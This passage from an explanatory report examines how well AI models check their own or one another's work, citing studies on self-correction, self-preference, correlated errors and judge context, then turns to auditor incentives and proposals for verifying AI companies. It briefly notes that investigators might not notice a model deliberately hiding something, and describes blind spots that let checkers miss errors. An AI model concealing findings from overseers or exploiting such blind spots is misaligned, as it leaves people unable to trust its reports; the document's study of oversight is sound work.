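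Separate authorship works much better here than it did for Knight and Leveson, because two programmers may easily make the same mistake about angles, but neither will write Thompson's back door by accident. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source, which is verification in the strict sense. Somebody still has to read the source to find out whether it does anything objectionable.

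### When a second instrument confirms less

Another pass from the old checker is sometimes worth at least as much as a pass from a new one. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, using a model in which an instrument is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random.

Suppose 20% of the checkers in a large pool are reliable, and the rest pass 10% of answers at random, right or wrong. Checkers drawn from this pool receive 1,000 wrong answers and 1,000 correct ones, and each answer gets two checks.

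| | Wrong answers passed twice | Correct answers passed twice | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same checker both times | 8 | 208 | 3.7% |
| Two different checkers | 6.4 | 78.4 | 7.5% |

An unreliable checker in this pool passes the same answer twice only 1% of the time. So two passes from one checker are good evidence that it is reliable, and that its verdict is therefore right, whereas two passes from different checkers are weaker evidence that either is reliable.

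In the simple case where the instruments test the hypothesis directly, the same instrument confirms more whenever

(1 − r)(1 − a) > ½,

where r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report. The example gives 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. An instrument must therefore be more likely than not to be unreliable, and an unreliable one must give positive reports less than half the time. A lax checker that waves most things through cannot meet the condition.

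The exception also requires an unreliable instrument to produce each reading independently of the last. Roxanne's stuck needle would have shown the same reading however often she looked at it. If an unreliable checker repeats its first verdict, a second check by it adds nothing, and a different checker is better after all. Shared errors are more like the stuck needle than a random reading. Bovens and Hartmann's result is therefore a reason to repeat a test with an erratic instrument, but not to have a model recheck a contract it has consistently misread.

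### Measuring independence

In practice, nobody knows in advance whether a checker shares 60% of a model's errors or none. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure this overlap when one AI builds software and another tests it. The tester examines two sets of programs with known flaws, one produced by the builder and one from other sources. The *coincident-failure ratio* is the tester's miss rate on the builder's flaws divided by its miss rate on the others. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the tester is more likely to miss this builder's flaws than flaws from other sources. In the worked example, the checker missed 68% of the model's errors. If it missed 20% of errors from other sources, the ratio would be 3.4.

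The mathematics behind the ratio goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985. Let b be the chance that the builder makes an error on a given task, and t the chance that the tester misses it. If the two act independently on each task, the share of tasks on which an error escapes is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when the same tasks are hard for both. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder errs on 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, and the tester misses 5% of errors on the easy ones and 35% on the hard ones. Averaged over all tasks, the builder's error rate is 10% and the tester's miss rate is 20%, so if their failures were independent, 2% of tasks would end in an undetected error. The true figure is 3.2%, because the builder makes most of its errors where the tester is weakest. This can happen even if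 neither copied from the other. Ghanem argues that common training data and a common model family increase the effect, and that two companies with separate management and finances may still license the same model. Organisational separation is therefore a poor guide to the ratio.

Ghanem has not tried the measure out, and the ratio can mislead. A tester that approves everything misses 100% of both sets, so it gets a ratio of 1 and counts as perfectly independent even though it is useless. Interpreting the ratio also requires knowing where the comparison flaws came from. If they were unusually easy to spot, even a tester that shared nothing with the builder would get a high ratio. Running several testers on the same two sets would help reveal this, since the easy flaws would raise all of their ratios. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each kind of flaw, and again whenever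 either model changes.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures how often programs written by AI fail the same tests. If two programs each fail 6 tests out of 30, chance would lead both to fail the same test in 6 × 6 ÷ 30, or 1.2, cases on average. A larger overlap counts as correlation. Because some tests are harder than others, the paper analyses ordinary and extreme inputs separately.

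They also express the overlap as the share of the improvement possible with independent programs that a majority vote actually delivers. Across programs from twelve models, that share was 44% for votes among five programs, and less than 30% when all five came from the same model. This figure may be more useful to a buyer than a correlation, because it shows how much of the expected benefit the extra programs provide.

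All such measurements depend on observing failures. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in ten billion runs. At one run per second, the first joint failure would take more than 300 years on average. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the arguments for taking it as an axiom are also too weak.

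## Can AI models check their own work, or one another's?

Flight software fails too rarely for anyone to measure whether two versions of it fail independently, but language models make enough mistakes to count. Since 2023, researchers have been counting how many of its own mistakes a model catches and how many a second model catches. The evaluated system in these experiments is always a model, and the company that built it matters here only because two models from the same company may be similar.

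### Asking a model to look again

The simplest self-check is to ask the model whether its answer is right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* on four models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model answered a question, criticised its answer, and then answered again in light of the criticism. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Many of the wrong options in that test sound relevant, and asking the model to reconsider seems to have pushed it towards them.

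Earlier papers had reported that self-correction worked, but in some of them the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. If its first answer was right, the process ended, so the model couldn't replace it with a wrong one. With the same help, GPT-4's score on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. An outside check that only flagged wrong answers therefore helped more than the model's own written criticism.

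Another reported success came from a poor starting prompt. On a writing task with set requirements, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the request for criticism had also explained the task better than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

These percentages don't necessarily apply to the models of 2026. The experiment also doesn't show why the models failed. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize their mistakes, or had it and not used it.

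### Planting the same error twice

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated the two explanations by putting the same error in two places. In Tsui's illustration, the question is "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is 3. The error appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. The model corrected the user at some length but did not correct the 3 in its own reply.

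The test used 286 trivial questions of this sort, 1,313 school maths problems with errors that GPT-4.1 had written into the solutions, and 448 problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui scored each model by

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its "own" error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

On average, 14 openly available models recovered from 64.5% fewer errors when the errors were in their own replies than when the same errors were in a user's message. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of them in its own reply.

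When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, so the models were already able to correct themselves. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the models' training data. People who write example answers for a model to imitate leave out their mistakes, and in five common collections of such examples, the median answer contained no word like "wait" or "however" that might signal a change of mind. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

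Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot, and a few recovered slightly more often from their own errors than from the user's. The 64.5% figure applies to older, non-reasoning models.

But planted errors make self-checking look easier than it is. Most of them were errors the model would not have made itself. Tsui also collected errors models had made unprompted and left uncorrected, and presented those as coming from the user. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a model as its own validator. Tsui treats this figure as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch.

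People often recommend having a fresh session of the same model do the checking. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* does so on the theory that a session with no memory of the original reasoning won't be biased toward it. The paper cites the 64.5% in support but reports no measurements of its own. Tsui's results suggest that a fresh session would catch slips much better than misunderstandings. However, Tsui only moved the error into the user's message, and explicitly telling the model to look for faults might work better.

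### Do models favour their own answers?

A model that grades its own work may also be partial to it, a tendency usually called *self-preference*. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 judge summaries. The models rated their own summaries above those by other models and by people, although human annotators thought them equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more.

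However, a model should prefer its own answers when they are better, and summaries have no answer key to show whether they are. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used maths, general knowledge and programming tasks, where answers can be checked. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, seeing each pair in both orders. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it, and the strong ones were mostly right to prefer their own. When Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate of the eleven, chose its own answer on maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, it was right about 97% of the time.

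But Chen and colleagues also looked at just the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer in 86% of those cases on maths and 73% on general knowledge. Weaker models did so less often.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 such pairs, and it votes for itself in all 95 and in four of the other five. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself, or 96%, are correct, yet it has missed four of its five mistakes. A buyer who relies on a pass needs a low miss rate, and in this experiment the better models tended to miss a larger share of their mistakes, though they made fewer. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

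A judge that appears to favour its own answers may simply be guessing because it cannot solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, authorship does not explain its vote. They reran four earlier studies with this control, and about half of the results lost their statistical significance. On a reading test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 33.5% of its vote, but it gave other models' wrong answers more.

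Some favouritism remained after the control, and it may grow with model size. On a test of general helpfulness, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) showed none. In larger Qwen2.5 models, the excess vote for their own inferior answers was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. All these models date from 2025 or before, so the experiment can't show whether the trend continued in later ones.

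The remedy depends on why a model favors its own work. If the judge is partial to that work, another judge of equal ability would solve the problem. But Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the measured preference to judges being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones on the questions involved, and an equally able replacement may do no better on those questions.

### A model that learned to mark its own proofs

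The best evidence for self-checking comes from mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs in ordinary language, grades them, and revises them until it finds nothing wrong. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

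For the hardest problems, the model began with 64 candidate proofs and graded each of them 64 times. It then revised the most promising ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts marked the results. The proofs that fully solved their problems had passed every check, and when the model had not fully solved a problem, it had usually found the real faults in its proof. So a pass from this model was informative, at least on competition problems.

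Before the training, it was not. When the researchers asked their proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed this in three steps:

1. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a verifier to reproduce their scores.
2. The verifier could earn full marks by predicting the right score while inventing the faults behind it. So the mathematicians also graded the verifier's critiques, and the team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the alleged faults existed.
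3. The team trained the proof writer to grade itself. About three-quarters of its reward depended on the proof and the rest on the self-assessment, which had to match the verifier's score and cite genuine faults. Admitting an error therefore paid better than denying it.

In the last two rounds of training, software labelled the proofs instead of mathematicians. It collected many critiques of each new proof, kept the faults that most meta-checks confirmed, and labelled the proof correct if no fault survived. Shao and colleagues compared these labels with expert judgement and report that they agreed well. That comparison was essential because, if the verifier could never detect some kind of error, the software would have labelled proofs containing it as correct, and training on those labels would have taught the next verifier to accept it.

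So the model had a lot of outside help, most of it before anyone used the model. Experts set the standards for proofs and then for critiques, and they marked the final exam. The reasoning models in Tsui's experiment had similar help, since models of this kind learn to backtrack in training that rewards them for reaching known correct answers.

This is still a real change from 2023, because an outsider who trains and then audits a self-checker has much less to do than one who reads every proof. But self-checking works for proofs partly because a logical gap is an error in any problem. A model trained by mathematicians could find every logical slip in a program and still lack the information to determine whether a particular letting agency starts its notice period today or tomorrow.

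### Do different models make different mistakes?

If a model misses its own mistakes, a model from another company can check its work instead. This helps less the more often the two models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They ignored correct answers because any two accurate models will agree on most of those.

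| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, when both wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Suppose a judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. It will pass a wrong answer only if it chose the same wrong answer. Suppose also that it is wrong on half of the questions the first model got wrong. If it picked among three wrong options at random on those questions, it would pass about 17% of the first model's errors. At Helm's rate of agreement, it would pass 30%.

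Kim and colleagues tested almost exactly this kind of judge by using one model's answers as the key for grading the rest. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct, and the effect was greater for models from the same company as the judge. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked right answers as mistakes when its own answer was wrong.

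Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often, by about 13.5 points on Helm and about 5 on Hugging Face. Sometimes the similarity had no obvious reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

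Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would both be right on 81% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 95%, the score is

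(0.95 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813) = 0.73.

Zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and one means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that give high probability to the same answers count as similar even if their final answers differ.

They then had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this is because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but a clear relationship remained after correcting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on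 a multiple-choice version of the questions.

Finally, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty probably accounts for little of this trend. Accurate models might make the same errors because they miss only hard questions, which have one especially tempting wrong option, but similarity rose only slightly on the harder questions.

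If the trend continued, a second opinion from another vendor's model would become less useful each year while people relied on it more. Neither group could show that the trend would continue, because both studied models from early 2025 or earlier and used mainly multiple-choice tests.

### Judges from different vendors in 2026

A more recent test suggests that the problem has not gone away. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five judges on about 5,000 verdicts that had human labels, covering chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies, among other material. Three were low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation.

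Although these designs are quite different, Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time on the errors that Jev had made most confidently, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The vendors' more expensive models repeated those errors too.

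They also calculated what a buyer would gain by having a decision model settle the cases it was sure about and pass the rest to a language model. These combinations saved money, but the best one beat the best single judge by only 2.7 percentage points, even with the cut-off for passing on cases chosen in hindsight. With the more expensive language models as the second stage, the largest gain was 1.7 points.

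"Wrong" here means disagreeing with the human raters, and raters have unwritten habits. On the learners' essays, Jev and two of the language models matched the human grade about 13% to 15% of the time, while human raters matched one another about 51% of the time. On six of the seven sets that used graded scales, Jev and all three language models were harsher on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch note that unstated conventions could produce this pattern. If teachers go easy on learners and the rubric doesn't mention it, every judge that follows the rubric will differ from the teachers in the same direction, whichever company made it. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore come from not being told the raters' conventions rather than from a shared blind spot.

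### What the judge can see

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of how much a judge's verdict can depend on what it is shown. Someone asked an AI system what it usually costs to add a storey to a house. The system looked up three passages and replied that they did not give enough information to tell, although the first gave a cost per square foot. The reply sounded careful, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. When the judge saw the passages as well, it flagged the error.

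Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho repeated the comparison on a large set of claims with known labels, using three judges whose prices differed more than tenfold. They scored each judge by averaging the share of bad claims it flagged and the share of good claims it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Adding the source text therefore raised scores by about ten times the difference between the best and worst judge.

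More text isn't always better, though. The most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of its value for finding errors. A plausible but wrong document of the same length increased false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. When Kumar and colleagues added a correct reference summary next to a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. An article can be summarised well in many ways, and a judge that is shown one good summary may treat the others as mistakes.

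Feedback from an uninformed judge can also make a model's work worse. In one experiment, a model had to write text that obeyed a set of constraints, and it initially satisfied 84% of them. After it revised its work using comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, it satisfied 70%. A model simply asked to revise reached 87%, and one given an accurate list of its failures reached 90%. Similarly, in 2023, criticism that added no new information made GPT-4's answers worse.

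Kumar and colleagues made 83 specific predictions before running their experiments, based on a theory of how machines regulate themselves. Of the 81 they could test, only 32 met the bar they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. They base their advice on the measurements rather than the theory, which seems right.

A separate group reached a similar result using user complaints. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took good answers and damaged them in ways that were easy to overlook. For example, they might delete the condition from a database command so that it erased every account, not only the inactive ones. A model then tried to repair the answer, once with a user's complaint and once without. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the damaged answers with the complaint and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B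 fixed 77.9% with the complaint and 42.7% without it.

The researchers then picked out the cases where only the version guided by the complaint had fixed the fault, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better, without showing it the complaint. For Gemini 3 Flash's repairs, it chose the working version only 54.6% of the time. On real conversations the figure was 34%, but that number is much less reliable because the automated labels for what counted as fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators.

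They also found that a model is least reliable at judging the kind of work it does badly itself. Gemini 3 Flash was given pairs of repairs by the smaller model and had to pick the one repair in each pair that had worked. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases for faults it could fix unaided, and in 72.2% for faults it had needed the complaint to fix. A company that fixes only the faults such a judge reports will tend to be left with the ones the model could not have fixed either.

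### Another vendor, more information or a working tool?

No one has yet compared all three on the same set of errors, so any ranking is tentative. Changing the vendor appears to add the least. It removes the judge's bias towards its own answers and some of the similarity between related models, so it is worth doing if it costs nothing. But the best combination in the 2026 comparison gained less than three percentage points, and the buyer still had to know which judge to trust on which cases.

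Where it applies, a tool that runs code can do much better than a model acting as judge, because it shows directly what a program prints. In the programming part of Chen and colleagues' experiment, large models including Qwen2.5-72B preferred their own failing program to another model's working one in roughly half to three-quarters of cases. Running the tests would have identified every one of those failing programs, because Chen and colleagues used the same tests to decide which programs failed.

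But someone has to specify what the code should print, and running it adds an outside check only to the extent that those expected results come from somewhere other than the model, such as the customer or a set of past cases. In the letting agency's twenty tests, the expected results came from the model. Most of what language models write cannot be run, so it cannot be checked this way.

Simple tools can sometimes check ordinary text too. Kumar and colleagues built one around a small program that decides only whether one statement follows from another. In answers based on a document, the tool found 92.7% of the errors when given the source, while a language model given the same source found 91.5%. The tool also raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It was almost useless on summaries because they paraphrase too freely.

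Giving the judge the right information is the best-supported way to improve checks of ordinary text, and this finding is the least likely to go out of date. The percentages for self-correction and self-preference describe models from 2025 or earlier, and better training has already reduced some of them. But training cannot supply facts about a particular case that the judge isn't given. Suppose two letting agencies use the same program, but one agency's contracts count notice from the day it arrives and the other's count from the day after. A judge that sees only the program has no basis for giving the agencies different verdicts, so it will be wrong about one of them however capable it is.

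## Why should a validator answer for the consequences?

Suppose the supplier of the letting agency's program hires a consultant to check it. The consultant has the contract and a calendar and sees that the program is a day early, but keeps quiet because the supplier has promised more work next year. The tenants are no better off than if the consultant had missed the mistake.

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit in a way that covers both failures. It is the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and also report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. For any one fault,

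chance that it comes out = chance of finding it × chance of reporting it once found.

Competence and error independence raise the first factor. Organisational independence and accountability mostly raise the second, although a validator with something to lose will probably look harder too.

Two hypothetical auditors each examine 100 companies with faulty accounts. The first is very able but needs its clients' goodwill. It finds 90 of the faults and reports 40% of those, so 36 become public. The second is less able but doesn't care whether its clients like it. It finds 60 and reports 95% of them, so 57 become public. If better tools let the first auditor find 99 faults, it would still report only about 40. If it instead reported 95% of the 90 it already finds, about 86 would become public. Anyone who applies Bayes' rule to the first auditor's clean reports should use a miss rate of 64%, because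 that is the share of faults it fails to report, even though it overlooks only 10%.

A more capable AI model could make a validator much better at finding faults and still leave the public poorly informed, if the people who receive the model's findings decide which ones to pass on. In this section, the evaluated system is usually a company, because companies can hire, pay and dismiss their validators.

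### What an auditor stands to lose

DeAngelo explains why an auditor would report a fault even when the client is paying it. Taking on a new client costs money because the auditor has to learn how the business works, so it bids low for the first year and expects to earn the money back later. The client can then threaten to leave before the auditor has earned it back. But the auditor's other clients may also leave if they find out that it hides faults. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) describes these future earnings as a "collateral bond" against cheating.

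Suppose an auditor has 20 equally profitable clients, and one will leave if the auditor reports a fault. Reporting it leaves the auditor with 19 clients. Hiding it keeps all 20 unless the fault is exposed, in which case they all leave. Hiding the fault pays only if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 20. For an auditor with two clients, the threshold is 1 in 2. This is why DeAngelo expected large audit firms to be more independent than small ones.

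Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded, because nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall as they get to know a client. They also found it unclear why a larger bond should make an auditor better at discovering faults, as opposed to reporting them.

Some evidence suggests that the bond works. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied local offices of the five biggest accounting firms, where losing one large client could hurt. The offices were tougher on their larger clients, and among companies in financial trouble, the larger clients were more likely to get a formal warning that they might not survive the year. Reynolds and Francis attributed this to fear of lawsuits and lost reputation, since a bad audit of a prominent company does more damage. (Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five.) The finding is about averages, though. Arthur Andersen,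 another of the five, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its audits of Enron, a very large client of its Houston office.

Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, concluded that American audit opinions are extremely accurate, although the audit regulator had reported deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected. They estimate that when companies disclose material corrections to their accounts, the resulting losses total about 0.025% of the stock market's value each year. That estimate can't include errors that nobody found.

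### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed a certificate and could lose it for filing a false report, but this threat did not work. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while taking the measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

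Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, persuaded the regulator to try something else. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 under the old rules, and made four changes for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
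2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money, not from the plant.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

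Near the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the backchecks found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19% of the backchecks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points.

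At the plants under the new rules, false reports of compliance were 81% less common, though auditors still overstated compliance by about 5 points. They also still reported too many soot readings just under the limit, so some cheating apparently continued. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new ones. The improvement therefore can't have come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

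Six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Part of the average difference also came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

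### What can the second year separate?

The new rules made the auditors both independent of the plants and accountable to somebody else, so nobody can tell how much independence and accountability each contributed to the 81%. Duflo and colleagues think each part of the reform depends on the others. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still report whatever the plant wanted. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with backchecks. And random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

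The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules gradually fell, presumably because the plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.257 standard deviations relative to the other plants, then gradually fell again. The plants are unlikely to have suddenly become dirtier just as their auditors' pay changed, so the bonus probably made the independent auditors more honest.

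This evidence is weaker than the rest because every auditor in the scheme became eligible for the bonus at once, so there was no randomly assigned comparison group. The number of audit firms working under the new rules also rose from 18 to 27 between the two years, and the newcomers may have reported differently. Auditors already faced some accountability in the first year, since they knew about the backchecks and may have feared being dropped. The jump suggests that stronger accountability adds something to independence, but it can't show what either would achieve alone.

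Another part of the project tested more frequent inspections without changing the auditors. The team's companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes how retired officials roughly doubled government inspections at some plants, from two a year to four. The plants received more citations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought that several steps still separated an inspection from the threat of punishment.

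### Can an AI model answer for anything?

A language model that checks another company's model owns no money and holds no licence, so a court could take nothing from it. It might still be right more often than any human auditor. Requiring validators to be personally accountable would rule out such a model however accurate it was. That seems too strict, since people already rely on instruments such as thermometers, which can't be held accountable either.

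The usual reply is that somebody else can bear the loss if a model's verdict is wrong. The evaluation firm that uses the model can sign the verdict and compensate customers who relied on it, or an insurer can pay on the firm's behalf. For those customers, this is as good as being paid by the model. The firm is also the right party to put under pressure because, unlike the model, it could lose a contract by reporting a fault, and it probably reads the model's findings before anyone outside does.

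The reply is less convincing about the faults the model fails to find. A penalty can improve those verdicts only if the firm can do something about them, such as trying the model on cases with known answers, having people repeat a sample of its work, or turning down jobs that are too hard for it. If nobody at the firm can tell a good verdict from a bad one, the firm will pay for its mistakes without learning to avoid them. Nor would a fine on the firm deter a model that deliberately hid something, and the investigators at OpenAI were not sure they would have noticed if their model had done so.

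The firm must also be able to pay. A company with $2 million in the bank has the same amount to lose from a $10 million mistake as from a $10 billion one.

### Who should choose and pay the validators of AI companies?

In one widely discussed design, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private verification organisations, which compete to certify that developers meet those outcomes. Several American states passed laws along these lines in 2026. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, whose version the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters of the design argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any government agency, and that competition will keep their standards up to date.

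Developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, who could then compete by being lenient. Supporters can reply that a verifier that certifies dangerous systems will lose its licence, but the auditors in Gujarat could also have lost theirs. Supporters can also point out that financial auditors manage reasonably well under the same arrangement, but those auditors have hundreds of clients, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. DeAngelo's argument implies that a verifier with four equal clients would expect to earn more by hiding a fault whenever the chance of exposure is below 1 in 4.

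The design can avoid that flaw. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes separating who pays from who evaluates by collecting the money into a fund and distributing it to qualified organisations. This is much like Gujarat's central pool and, judging by the evidence from there, should be combined with random assignment and repeat checks.

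**Compulsory liability insurance** is the alternative that *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers. Developers would have to buy cover for the harm they cause, so an insurer that approved a careless developer would lose its own money. LawAI points out that insurers benefit directly when their customers have fewer accidents, which is why car insurers pay for safety training and install devices that monitor driving. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, give an older example. The fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped found in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick and spread knowledge of fire prevention. (All three work for a company that insures AI.)

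An insurer also competes for customers, but if it wins them by underestimating the risk, it pays for the mistake. That is an advantage over a verifier that collects its fee either way. But the insurer has to be able to see the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that insurers can't tell which models their customers run or whether those customers have the safety controls they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to price the risk but not to make customers reduce it.

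An insurer also has an interest only in harm for which its customer is legally liable. Noema argues that current American law makes AI developers liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. If that is right, a developer could cause a great deal of damage at no cost to its insurer, and the insurer would have no reason to look for it.

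An insurer also has too little incentive to prevent losses larger than it can pay. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and its insurer has $500 million. The expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $5 million, so it has a twentieth of the incentive it should have. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests requiring developers to issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster occurs. Trout (2024) would have the government cover the largest losses, with compulsory participation and fees that reflect each developer's risk. One of his reasons is that governments would otherwise face the bill after a disaster. He concedes that this reason doesn't apply to existential risks, because no government could pay for those either.

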